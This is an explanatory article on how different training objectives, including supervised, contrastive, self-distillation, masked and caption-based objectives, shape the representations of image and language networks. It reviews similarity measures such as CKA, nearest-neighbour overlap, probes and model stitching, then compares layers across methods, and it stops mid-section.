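# How the training objective shapes what neural networks represent

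## What is a training objective, and what does each one ask of a network?

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy network has a few thousand, and the large systems now in use have billions. Training means changing these numbers in small steps to reduce a measured error, called the loss. The training objective is the loss together with the prediction task that defines it, such as naming the animal in a photograph, filling in the missing part of a picture, or guessing the next word. Most people who use a trained network don't care much about the task itself. They want the internal description of images or text that the network built during training, because a description good enough for naming animals may also work for sorting X-rays or guiding a robot. So it matters whether training on a different task would have produced a different description.

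### Layers, encoders and heads

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous one and produces a new list, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, often as a direction in the space of such lists and sometimes as a single number, called a unit. Engineers usually divide the network into an encoder, which contains most of the layers and produces the representation they want to keep, and a head, a few final layers that turn that representation into the output used to compute the loss. They typically discard the head after training.

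The standard encoder for images is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts a picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token (a term from language models, where a token is a word or part of one), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra token, called the class token or CLS, goes before the patch tokens and corresponds to no part of the image. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information between all the tokens, and then a small network transforms each token separately. By the last layer, the class token has collected information from the whole picture, and the head takes only that vector as input. The final patch tokens matter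 for tasks such as outlining objects.

### Losses for images

A photograph captioned "our brown dog on the grass" shows a brown Labrador standing left of centre on a lawn. A network might record the dog's breed, colour and position, as well as the background. The common losses differ considerably in how they reward recording each of these.

**Supervised classification** uses human labels. The head gives each class $k$ a score $s_k$, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right class $y$:

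$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

ImageNet has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, and many of the classes are dog breeds, so a network lowers its loss by identifying the breed. If the label were just "dog", telling breeds apart would not lower the loss. Colour helps only a little, since Labradors come in several colours, and the dog's position in the picture doesn't help. A lawn in the background helps to the extent that dogs appear on lawns more often than sharks do, and the loss doesn't penalise that shortcut.

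**Contrastive learning** does without labels. In SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of each of $N$ pictures by cropping, flipping, blurring and distorting the colours. An encoder and a small head turn every view into a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same picture the loss, known as InfoNCE, is

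$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how heavily the closest wrong matches count. The network has to pick out the partner view from among all the others, more than 16,000 of them at the largest batch size Chen and colleagues tried. Anything that survives the alterations and sets this photograph apart will do. Breed helps, and so does the lawn, on an equal footing, because the loss contains no notion of which one the picture is "of". Position is nearly worthless, since cropping and flipping move the dog around. Colour would be an excellent clue if the program left it alone, which is why it doesn't.

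An encoder can keep information that its training objective allows the network to discard. Chen and colleagues added random rotations to the training and then tested whether a small classifier could recover the rotation applied, where guessing gives 25%. The classifier reached 25.6% using the head's output, so the information was gone by then, but 67.6% using the encoder's representation, which is the head's input. The head, which is removed after training, had done most of the discarding. Finding out what an encoder actually discards therefore requires an experiment.

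**Self-distillation** drops the wrong matches as well. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, presented a method called DINO, with two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The teacher sees two large crops $x_1^g, x_2^g$ of a picture; the student sees these and several small ones, the whole set being $V$. Each network outputs a probability distribution ($P_t$ and $P_s$) over a fixed number of slots that have no assigned meaning, and training lowers the cross-entropy between them:

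$$L = \sum_{x\in\{x_1^g,x_2^g\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V,\ x'\neq x} H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big), \qquad H(a,b)=-\sum_k a_k\log b_k$$

This loss updates only the student. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, so DINO adjusts the teacher's output in two ways to prevent this. Centring subtracts a running average so that no dimension dominates, and sharpening keeps the distribution from becoming uniform.

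For the Labrador, a crop showing one ear has to yield the same output as the whole scene. Properties that can be inferred from a part are therefore useful, such as the dog's breed. The background is useful too, because a crop of bare grass also has to match the whole scene. Colour distortion and cropping again make colour and position much less useful. Yet Caron and colleagues found that the class token's attention in the last layer traces the outlines of objects, although nobody had trained it to do so. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks taken from a DINO network's attention score 45.9 on the Jaccard index, which measures their overlap with the true objects (100 is a perfect match), compared with 27.3 for a supervised network trained on the same data.

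**Masked-image modelling** goes back to the pixels. In the masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the encoder sees a random quarter of the patches, and a small decoder, which serves as the head, paints in the rest. With $M$ the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones, the loss is the average squared error:

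$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

Now the network needs both colour and position, because a brown patch in the wrong place raises the loss as much as a wrong colour in the right place. Knowing the breed helps only when it helps predict pixels, such as those of a hidden ear. The background matters in proportion to its area. If the dog fills a fifth of the frame, about four fifths of the patches that count towards the loss are lawn.

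There is some direct evidence that these different demands affect what networks represent. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to redraw pictures from an encoder's final representation alone, so that whatever varied between drawings was missing from the representation. Drawings from joint-embedding methods (those that match views, such as DINO) varied in left-right orientation, while those from MAE kept the original orientation. The decoder's depth also matters. When Kaiming He and colleagues kept the loss fixed and deepened MAE's decoder from one block to eight, the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features, rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. Their explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels, and with a deeper decoder those layers lie outside the encoder.

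**Language supervision** brings in the caption. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures. With $s_{ij}$ the scaled cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

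The first term rewards the network for picking the right caption for each picture, and the second for picking the right picture for each caption. The network therefore benefits from representing what people mention in captions. The owner of our Labrador mentioned brown and grass, so representing both helps match the photograph to its caption, especially as a batch of 32,768 pairs will contain many other dogs. The owner didn't mention the breed, so this photograph gives no direct reward for recognising it, though other people's captions will. Captions rarely include phrases like "left of centre", so there is little reward for representing position. Random cropping is the only alteration to the pictures, so colour remains a reliable cue for matching. Radford and colleagues chose this loss for its efficiency, after their first attempt, which predicted the caption word by word, learned to recognise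 ImageNet classes far more slowly.

**Denoising diffusion**, the objective behind many image generators, corrupts the whole picture at once. A program mixes the picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportions that depend on a noise level $t$, and the network estimates the noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

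Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise grows. He and colleagues class MAE as a kind of denoising autoencoder, so the two objectives are related, and similar information helps with the dog image. Colour, position and background are all useful, and breed is useful through its visible traces. Unlike in MAE, the noise level varies. Under light noise, neighbouring pixels are nearly enough to restore the fur. Under heavy noise, the network must rely mostly on a rough idea of what dogs on lawns look like.

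### Losses for text

Language models come with fewer choices, and all the common ones are cross-entropy over words. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the loss for causal language modelling as a sum over every position in a text $x_0,\dots,x_m$, and the loss for masked language modelling as a sum over a chosen set $A$ of hidden positions only, where $\bar{x}$ is the text with those words blanked out:

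$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\log P(x_{i+1}\mid x_0,\dots,x_i), \qquad L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in A}\log P(x_i\mid \bar{x})$$

In the sentence "The brown dog sleeps on the grass", a causal model has to predict "dog" from "The brown" alone, which "bear" or "envelope" could follow just as well. A masked model can also use "sleeps on the grass". The causal model's representation at each word therefore needs to encode only what helps predict later words, while the masked model's needs to encode what helps fill a gap using the words on both sides. The masked model also makes fewer predictions per sentence during training. BERT, the best-known masked model, typically hides 15% of the tokens, while a causal model makes a prediction at every step.

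In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads a damaged text $\tilde{x}$ and the decoder writes a target $y$ one token at a time, with loss $-\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})$. In T5, the damaged text is missing runs of words, and the target is just those runs. In BART, the decoder rewrites the entire original text from a version with words deleted or sentences shuffled. BART's encoder therefore has to pass on the words that weren't removed, because the decoder must reproduce them, while T5's encoder uses those words only to help the decoder predict the missing ones.

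### What current encoders train on

Clean examples of a single objective are becoming rare among leading image encoders. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, start from a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{DINO}} + L_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

The iBOT loss is a patch-level version of DINO, in which the student matches the teacher's output at hidden patches, and KoLeo spreads the representations in a batch evenly through the available space. Siméoni and colleagues used DINO, iBOT and KoLeo together to train a network of 6.7 billion parameters on 1.689 billion curated web images and some standard datasets. Classification kept improving throughout training, but after about 200,000 steps the patch tokens got worse at marking out objects. To remedy this, they added a fourth loss, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier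 copy of the network. When they switched it on, the iBOT loss fell faster and the DINO loss barely changed. That looks like good evidence that image-level and patch-level objectives shape different parts of what a single network encodes.

SigLIP 2, from Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), builds on image-caption training. Its main loss trains the network to judge separately whether each picture-caption pair in a batch belongs together, and a second loss trains a decoder to write captions and locate objects. The last fifth of training adds self-distillation and masked prediction. *TIPSv2* (2026) builds on a recipe that sums CLIP, DINO and iBOT loss terms, and *Sapiens2* (2026), an encoder for images of people, combines MAE's loss with a contrastive one.

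### Equal accuracy, same features?

Two networks trained on different objectives can classify ImageNet pictures equally well without having learned the same thing. If the test dogs are mostly photographed on lawns, a network that relies on a Labrador's ears and one that relies on the lawn could get the same score. To see how the objective affects what a network learns, we have to compare the representations themselves, using networks that differ only in their objective.

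Public models almost never differ only in their training objective. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) describes a typical set. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million curated images, MAE on ImageNet, and SigLIP on captioned pictures. VC-1 uses masked autoencoding, as MAE does, but was trained on thousands of hours of first-person video as well as ImageNet. If the features of DINOv2 and MAE differ, the cause may be the objective or the fact that DINOv2 had a hundred times more data.

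Differences in training data and model size can make it hard to isolate the effect of the objective. Siméoni and colleagues kept the objective fixed and replaced a raw pool of web images with their curated mixture. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.8% to 87.2%, while the score on iNaturalist, a test of telling species apart, rose from 70.1 to 87.0. Chen and colleagues trained a network without labels that matched the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional image encoder), but their network was four times as wide and about sixteen times as large.

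In the most trustworthy studies, researchers train all the networks themselves, using one architecture and one dataset. Shekhar and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on ImageNet with each objective, and linear probe accuracy was 77.8% for DINO and 67.7% for MAE. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, did the same with a larger transformer and the newer DINOv3 recipe, and got 83.4% for DINOv3 and 60.3% for MAE. The gap is about 10 points in the first study and 23 in the second, so the difference between joint embedding and masking can't be the only cause. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, used the same ResNet-50 for SimCLR and supervised learning, but trained SimCLR for 1,300 passes over the data with strong alterations to the images, and the supervised network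 for 300 with weaker ones. The alterations are part of SimCLR's task, so removing them would change the objective. Training time is also hard to match fairly. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave MAE about 160 passes in their main comparison, close to DINOv3's 200, but MAE's original recipe uses about 1,600.

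## How can two learned representations be judged alike or different?

Suppose researchers train two networks that differ only in their objective, then run the same thousand images through both. Each network produces a list of numbers for every image. Comparing these lists entry by entry is useless, because the order of the units is arbitrary and one network may have 512 units where the other has 2,048. A similarity measure therefore has to give the same score after certain changes to a representation, such as reordering its units. The common measures differ in which changes leave the score the same, so two networks can look nearly identical by one measure and far apart by another.

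Four images are enough to show how this happens. Model A has a single unit that encodes object type, model B has a single unit that encodes colour, and model C has both units.

| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| Blue car | +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| Red bird | −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) |
| Blue bird | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

### Comparing the similarities between images

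One way around the mismatched units is to ask which images each network treats as similar, and then compare the answers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' activations, with a row for each image, a column for each unit, and every column shifted to have mean zero. Linear CKA is

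$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For A and B, $Y^{\top}X$ is $1-1-1+1=0$, so CKA is 0. For A and C, $Y^{\top}X$ has the entries 4 (for the type unit) and 0 (for the colour unit), which gives 16 on top. Underneath, $X^{\top}X$ is 4, and $Y^{\top}Y$ has two 4s on its diagonal, with norm $\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$. CKA is therefore $16/(4\times5.66)\approx0.71$.

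CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling. If we rotate C by 45 degrees, its first unit responds only to red cars and blue birds, and neither unit encodes type by itself any more, but CKA with the original C is still 1. Stretching a single direction is another matter. If we make C's colour unit ten times larger, CKA with A drops from 0.71 to 0.01, although the type unit hasn't changed at all. Kornblith and colleagues explain why by rewriting the formula:

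$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the main patterns of variation across the images in each network, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the amounts of variance they account for. Patterns with large variance dominate the score, whether or not they are useful. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that redundancy has a similar effect. For example, if C recorded colour in two identical units, its CKA with A would be 0.45.

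Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map, including stretches, gives every pair of networks the same score when the networks have at least as many independent units as there are test images. In that case, a linear map can turn any representation into any other. The usual estimate of CKA is also biased upwards when there are few images and many units, a problem that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses.

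Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each image $i$, we find the set of $k$ images closest to it in the first network, $P_i$, and in the second, $Q_i$. The score is the fraction that the two sets share, averaged over all $n$ images:

$$S=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert P_i\cap Q_i\rvert$$

With $k=1$, the red car's neighbour is the blue car in A and the red bird in B. The other images follow the same pattern, so A and B score 0. In C, the blue car and the red bird are equally close to the red car, so A and C score 0.5 on average if we break ties at random. Making C's type unit 10% larger breaks every tie in favour of type, which raises the score for A and C to 1, while their CKA only rises from 0.71 to 0.77. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the neighbour measure depends on which images are neighbours, not on how far away they are.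 It therefore ignores rotation, uniform scaling and any distortion that leaves the neighbours the same.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose this measure after CKA had shown only a weak trend towards agreement among their models. They argued that it may not matter exactly how far apart a network places two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That seems reasonable, but it is a choice about what counts as similar. The score also depends on $k$, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score trivially reaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set. With 1,000 images, unrelated representations share about 1% of their neighbours at $k=10$ and about half at $k=500$, so raw scores need calibrating against chance.

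### Testing what a representation can do

A linear probe tests one representation at a time. Training one to predict labels $y_i$ from the frozen activations $x_i$ means solving

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}(Wx_i+b)_{y_i}$$

Applying an invertible linear map $M$ to the activations doesn't change how well a probe can do, because replacing $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ cancels it out. Stretching C's colour unit therefore makes no difference. A probe for type gets all four images right on A and on C, but it can get only two right on B, because the red car and the red bird have the same activation there.

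A probe's success shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. When applied to other models, the probes were right 66% of the time, a little better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. But when they erased the directions the probes relied on, an average of only 5.5% of answers changed across eight models.

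Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool. They feed a representation $r$ from one network through a small trainable connector $s$ into the later layers of another network, $g_{>\ell}$, and keep everything but the connector frozen. With $\mathcal{L}$ the test error, the stitching penalty is

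$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}(g_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(g)$$

Suppose A's later layers output "car" or "bird", while C's output both the colour and the type. Stitching from C to A works perfectly, since the connector just passes on the type unit. Stitching from A to C fails because no connector can recover the missing colour, so the stitched network labels at most half the images correctly. Unlike CKA, stitching has a direction, and comparing the two directions here shows that C represents the type information A's later layers use, as well as colour.

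The set of allowed connectors $\mathcal{S}$ determines which changes stitching ignores. A linear connector can undo any invertible linear map and can also discard units. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a connector that mixes channels at each image position but can't move information between positions. Scrambling the positions would therefore hurt the stitched network, but it wouldn't affect CKA if the same scrambling applied to every image.

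### SimCLR and supervised learning

Bansal and colleagues used both CKA and stitching to compare networks trained with different objectives. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one with labels and the other with SimCLR's contrastive loss. CKA between corresponding layers varied from 0.35 to 0.9, and the two networks were less similar by this measure than two supervised networks started from different random parameters. Yet stitching worked in both directions, with a penalty of at most 3 percentage points, about the same as for the two supervised networks. On ImageNet, SimCLR, DINO and another self-supervised method also stitched into a supervised ResNet-50, with penalties of up to 5 points.

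Models A and C show how both results can be true. If C's later layers only have to tell cars from birds, A can be stitched into C without loss, and C into A. Their CKA is still 0.71, or 0.01 if the colour unit is ten times larger. Stitching measures only what the later layers need for the task, while CKA counts everything in proportion to its variance. SimCLR is trained to tell each picture from thousands of others, which encourages it to encode a lot that doesn't help with ten classes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two networks differ only superficially, in directions irrelevant to classification. That is fair if classification is the goal, but those directions could matter for other uses of the features.

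A more serious problem is that stitching can succeed between networks that have learned different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise patches of plain colour. They joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers and trained the connector to map each colour to a digit. The stitched network scored 100% on the colours, while the digit network alone scored 99.0% on digits. Random noise also worked, provided it came in clusters, one for each class. An ImageNet network reached 96.6% accuracy when this noise was fed in before its third block, compared with 76.1% for the intact network on real pictures. Accuracy was only 4.8% when the noise was fed in before the first block. Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the representations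 are well clustered, regardless of what the clusters stand for.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found a related fault by stitching networks to themselves. A layer's best match within its own network should obviously be itself. With connectors trained on the class labels, as in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, this held for only 64% of layers in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. The connectors were producing activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive, but which still led to the right class. Balogh and Jelasity recommend training the connector to reproduce the receiving network's own activations $g_{\le\ell}(x)$ instead:

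$$\min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert s(r(x))-g_{\le\ell}(x)\rVert$$

With this method, every layer matched itself best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the method can be too strict because it penalises differences that the later layers would ignore. The paper proposes also matching the activations in the later layers, up to the one before the output.

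This seems to weaken the SimCLR result without overturning it. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network into a trained one, and this too lost little accuracy, so success in the early layers is weak evidence of shared learning. In the last layers, the SimCLR and supervised networks both separate the ten classes fairly well, and that clustering alone might explain why stitching works. The middle layers are probably the best evidence that SimCLR and supervised learning arrive at compatible features.

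### What to compare a score with

A CKA of 0.7 between networks trained on different objectives means little unless we know what two networks trained on the same objective would score. Different random starting parameters alone can push that score below 1, so the effect of the objective is only the additional difference. Repeated runs also help check the measure, since a layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other run. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time in ten-layer convolutional networks, while older methods based on canonical correlation did so at most 15.1% of the time. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, CKA was right 96% of the time for ResNet-18 but only 35% for the small vision transformer. Small differences in CKA between neighbouring transformer layers are therefore somewhat suspect.

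Untrained networks are the other necessary baseline, because architecture alone can make representations similar. Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average CKA was 0.612 between pairs of trained models and 0.864 between pairs of untrained models with random parameters. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower for trained pairs (0.435) than for untrained pairs (0.592), so the ordering isn't specific to CKA. Usama and Chang attribute the high similarity between untrained models to their common transformer design and conclude that training makes the models less alike. This is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' earlier finding that trained image networks resemble each other much more than they resemble untrained ones, because two networks can both change a lot during training and still end up less alike than they began.

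The choice of inputs matters just as much. If we test models A and B only on red cars and blue birds, their activations are identical, so the two models look the same under all four methods. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a close relative of CKA that correlates two tables of distances. For two systems built to transform their inputs in very different ways, the tables agreed closely on a set of birds and bicycles, but hardly at all on a set of dogs and aeroplanes. Real test sets may well contain unnoticed coincidences of this kind.

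Usama and Chang also found that similarity between trained models varied widely across inputs and layers, which a single average would hide. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that ten or more solved, although the order was reversed for mathematics. It was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after.

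No similarity measure is best everywhere. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran 24 measures through six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in their accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that differ in a known way: how many of their training labels were random, whether they could rely on a planted shortcut, or how heavily the training altered the inputs. The last checks whether distant layers score as less similar than neighbouring ones. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is based on shared neighbours, like mutual nearest neighbours, ranked first for vision. Even for language, CKA did poorly at detecting shortcuts in BERT,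 the masked language model, on a set of film reviews.

Klabunde and colleagues trained or fine-tuned all the networks in ReSi for classification, so none of its six tests checks whether a measure can tell a contrastive network from a supervised or masked one.

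## At which layers do supervised, contrastive and masked-image networks differ?

Supervised and contrastive networks have similar representations in most layers and diverge near the output, while masked autoencoders diverge from both much earlier. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained before 2023, in which researchers used CKA to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 confirm some of these findings and refute others.

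### Supervised and contrastive networks split near the output

Grigg and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 six times, three times with labels and three times with SimCLR, each from a different random start. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four groups. Each block computes an update $f_l$ and adds it to the activations $h_l$ that it received:

$$h_{l+1}=\max\big(0,\ h_l+f_l(h_l)\big)$$

CKA can compare either the update each block adds or the running total after each addition. The first few updates were similar under both objectives, perhaps because both need the same simple detectors of edges and stripes. Later updates differed a lot, yet the running totals at the same depth stayed very similar until the last group of blocks. The networks apparently reach similar representations by different steps. Some of this similarity may come from the architecture, because adding updates to a running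 total carries the early features that the networks share into later layers.

To find out what happens in the last group, Grigg and colleagues made two randomly altered versions of each test image and computed CKA between the two resulting sets of activations. A score of 1 would mean the alterations make no difference. For SimCLR, the score rose with depth, fastest in the last few layers. For the supervised network, it fell until the last group and then recovered slightly, even though its alterations were milder. They also computed CKA between each layer and the class labels. This score rose throughout both networks, but it rose sharply in the last group of the supervised one, where the loss pulls pictures of the same class together. The extreme form of this effect is known as neural collapse.

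The final layers of each network therefore fit its own loss. SimCLR still groups pictures by class to some extent without using labels, whereas training on labels doesn't make a network ignore the image alterations used to train SimCLR. Linear probe accuracy also rose with depth in both networks, so their representations became less similar while both got better at separating the classes.

Late layers vary more than early ones even when the objective is fixed. *ViT-Split* (2025) reports this for DINOv2 networks of different sizes, so some of the divergence that Grigg and colleagues saw may have little to do with labels. More specific evidence comes from *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), which sorts 900 images by simple properties such as colour warmth and measures what share of an image's nearest neighbours fall in the same category. In the early layers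 of every model tested, the share was above 48%. It dropped sharply in the later layers of two supervised networks, one a transformer and the other convolutional, but stayed high until late in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer that generates images pixel by pixel. In one example, the late-layer neighbours in DINOv2 and iGPT all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly grass of a similar texture, while those in the supervised convolutional network included logs and wooden floorboards.

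We would roughly expect this from the losses, because a lawn helps a network match two crops of one photograph. DINOv2 had far more training data than a typical ImageNet classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. But both supervised networks discarded the low-level information despite having different architectures, so the objective is a likely cause.

### Masked autoencoders depart early

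Shekhar and colleagues compared 12-block vision transformers trained on ImageNet with DINO, MAE and MoCo-v3, a contrastive method. DINO and MoCo-v3 had closely similar representations at each layer until the last three blocks. MAE was unlike both, though the first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs, and the rest resembled their second half. MAE's accuracy at classifying images by their 20 nearest neighbours also began to fall behind MoCo-v3's after the third block.

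The mismatch was greatest in the attention layers, which move information between patches, and in the normalisation layers just before them. Early and middle attention layers in MoCo-v3 had no counterpart anywhere in MAE. The fully connected layers, which process each token separately, were much more alike. This fits the two tasks, since matching two crops requires evidence from across the whole image, while the most useful evidence for filling in a missing patch is often in the patch next to it.

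Unlike DINO, MAE hides patches and reconstructs pixels. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shekhar and colleagues tested Masked Siamese Networks, which hide patches but learn to match views, as DINO does. Their layers resembled those of DINO and MoCo-v3 much more than those of MAE, so reconstruction seems to be responsible for the difference in MAE's layers.

They also asked whether the objective matters more than the architecture. A ResNet-50 and a transformer, both trained by joint embedding, had higher CKA with each other than two transformers did when one was trained by joint embedding and the other was an MAE. The result for reconstruction was weaker. At matching depths, an MAE transformer was about as similar to a convolutional network trained the same way as it was to a joint-embedding transformer. It was clearly more similar to the convolutional network only when the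 layers came from different depths.

Newer public models from the same family do not always have similar representations. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) uses CKA to compare the best layers of eight encoders on 8,000 pictures of hands. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.88, but CLIP and SigLIP 2, which both learn from captions, scored 0.41, less than the 0.52 between SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. The original SigLIP was closer to DINOv2 (0.70) than to SigLIP 2 (0.53). These models differ in training data and in many other ways, so the scores don't refute Shekhar and colleagues, but they suggest that other parts of training can matter more than the type of loss. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA was also almost uncorrelated with the difference in how well probes could read hand geometry from the two models (rank correlation 0.03).

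### The final layer, token by token

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) report results that at first seem to contradict the finding that MAE differs from the other networks. They compared transformers trained in six ways and found that the patch tokens of MAE, DINO and MoCo-v3 were highly similar to one another. Even MAE's class token, which has no loss of its own, was as similar to those of DINO and MoCo-v3 as to that of BEiT, another masked-image method.

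Walmer and colleagues compared only the output of the last block, while Shekhar and colleagues compared the separate operations inside every block. A transformer block adds its updates to a running total, as a ResNet block does, so MAE and DINO may have different attention updates but similar totals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the normalisation layers, which act on the running total, also differed. However, those layers multiply each unit by a learned factor, and scaling individual units changes CKA.

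The difference also depends on the type of token. Shekhar and colleagues found that class information gathers in the class token during the final blocks of joint-embedding transformers, but not in MAE. MAE trailed by less in the other tokens, which is compatible with high similarity between patch tokens.

MAE isn't representative of all masked-image methods. BEiT's patch tokens were less similar than MAE's to those of DINO and MoCo-v3. BEiT has no separate decoder, so its last layers must predict the hidden patches, while MAE leaves most of that prediction to its decoder.

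A high CKA in the last layer is also weak evidence of how useful the features are. Walmer and colleagues tested the frozen networks on several tasks at every block. The table shows the best score, and the block that produced it, for two of these tasks. The first is classifying ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours, using the class token. The second is matching keypoints, such as a bird's beak, between two pictures, using the patch tokens.

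| Training | Classification (%) | Best block | Keypoint matching (%) | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 | 12 | 28.6 | 9 |
| CLIP | 75.8 | 12 | 30.7 | 8 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 12 | 28.3 | 9 |
| MoCo-v3 | 71.6 | 12 | 25.9 | 9 |
| MAE | 45.2 | 12 | 22.7 | 11 |
| BEiT | 26.8 | 8 | 24.1 | 8 |

MAE reaches about 60% of DINO's score on classification and 80% on keypoints, so the gap is smaller for patch tokens, as the CKA results would suggest. Every network did best on keypoints before its last block, so comparing only final layers misses their best keypoint scores.

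### Attention range, frequency and texture

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mainly compares the attention layers of MoCo-v3 with those of SimMIM, a masked-image method with only a shallow head for reconstructing pixels. For each token, self-attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens. The attention distance is the average distance to the other tokens under these weights, so it is large when a token draws on remote parts of the picture. MoCo-v3 had much longer attention distances than SimMIM, especially in its later layers. DINO resembled MoCo-v3 in this respect, and MAE and BEiT resembled SimMIM.

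In MoCo-v3's later layers, moreover, all the tokens had almost the same attention map, which usually traced the outline of the main object. Park and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information:

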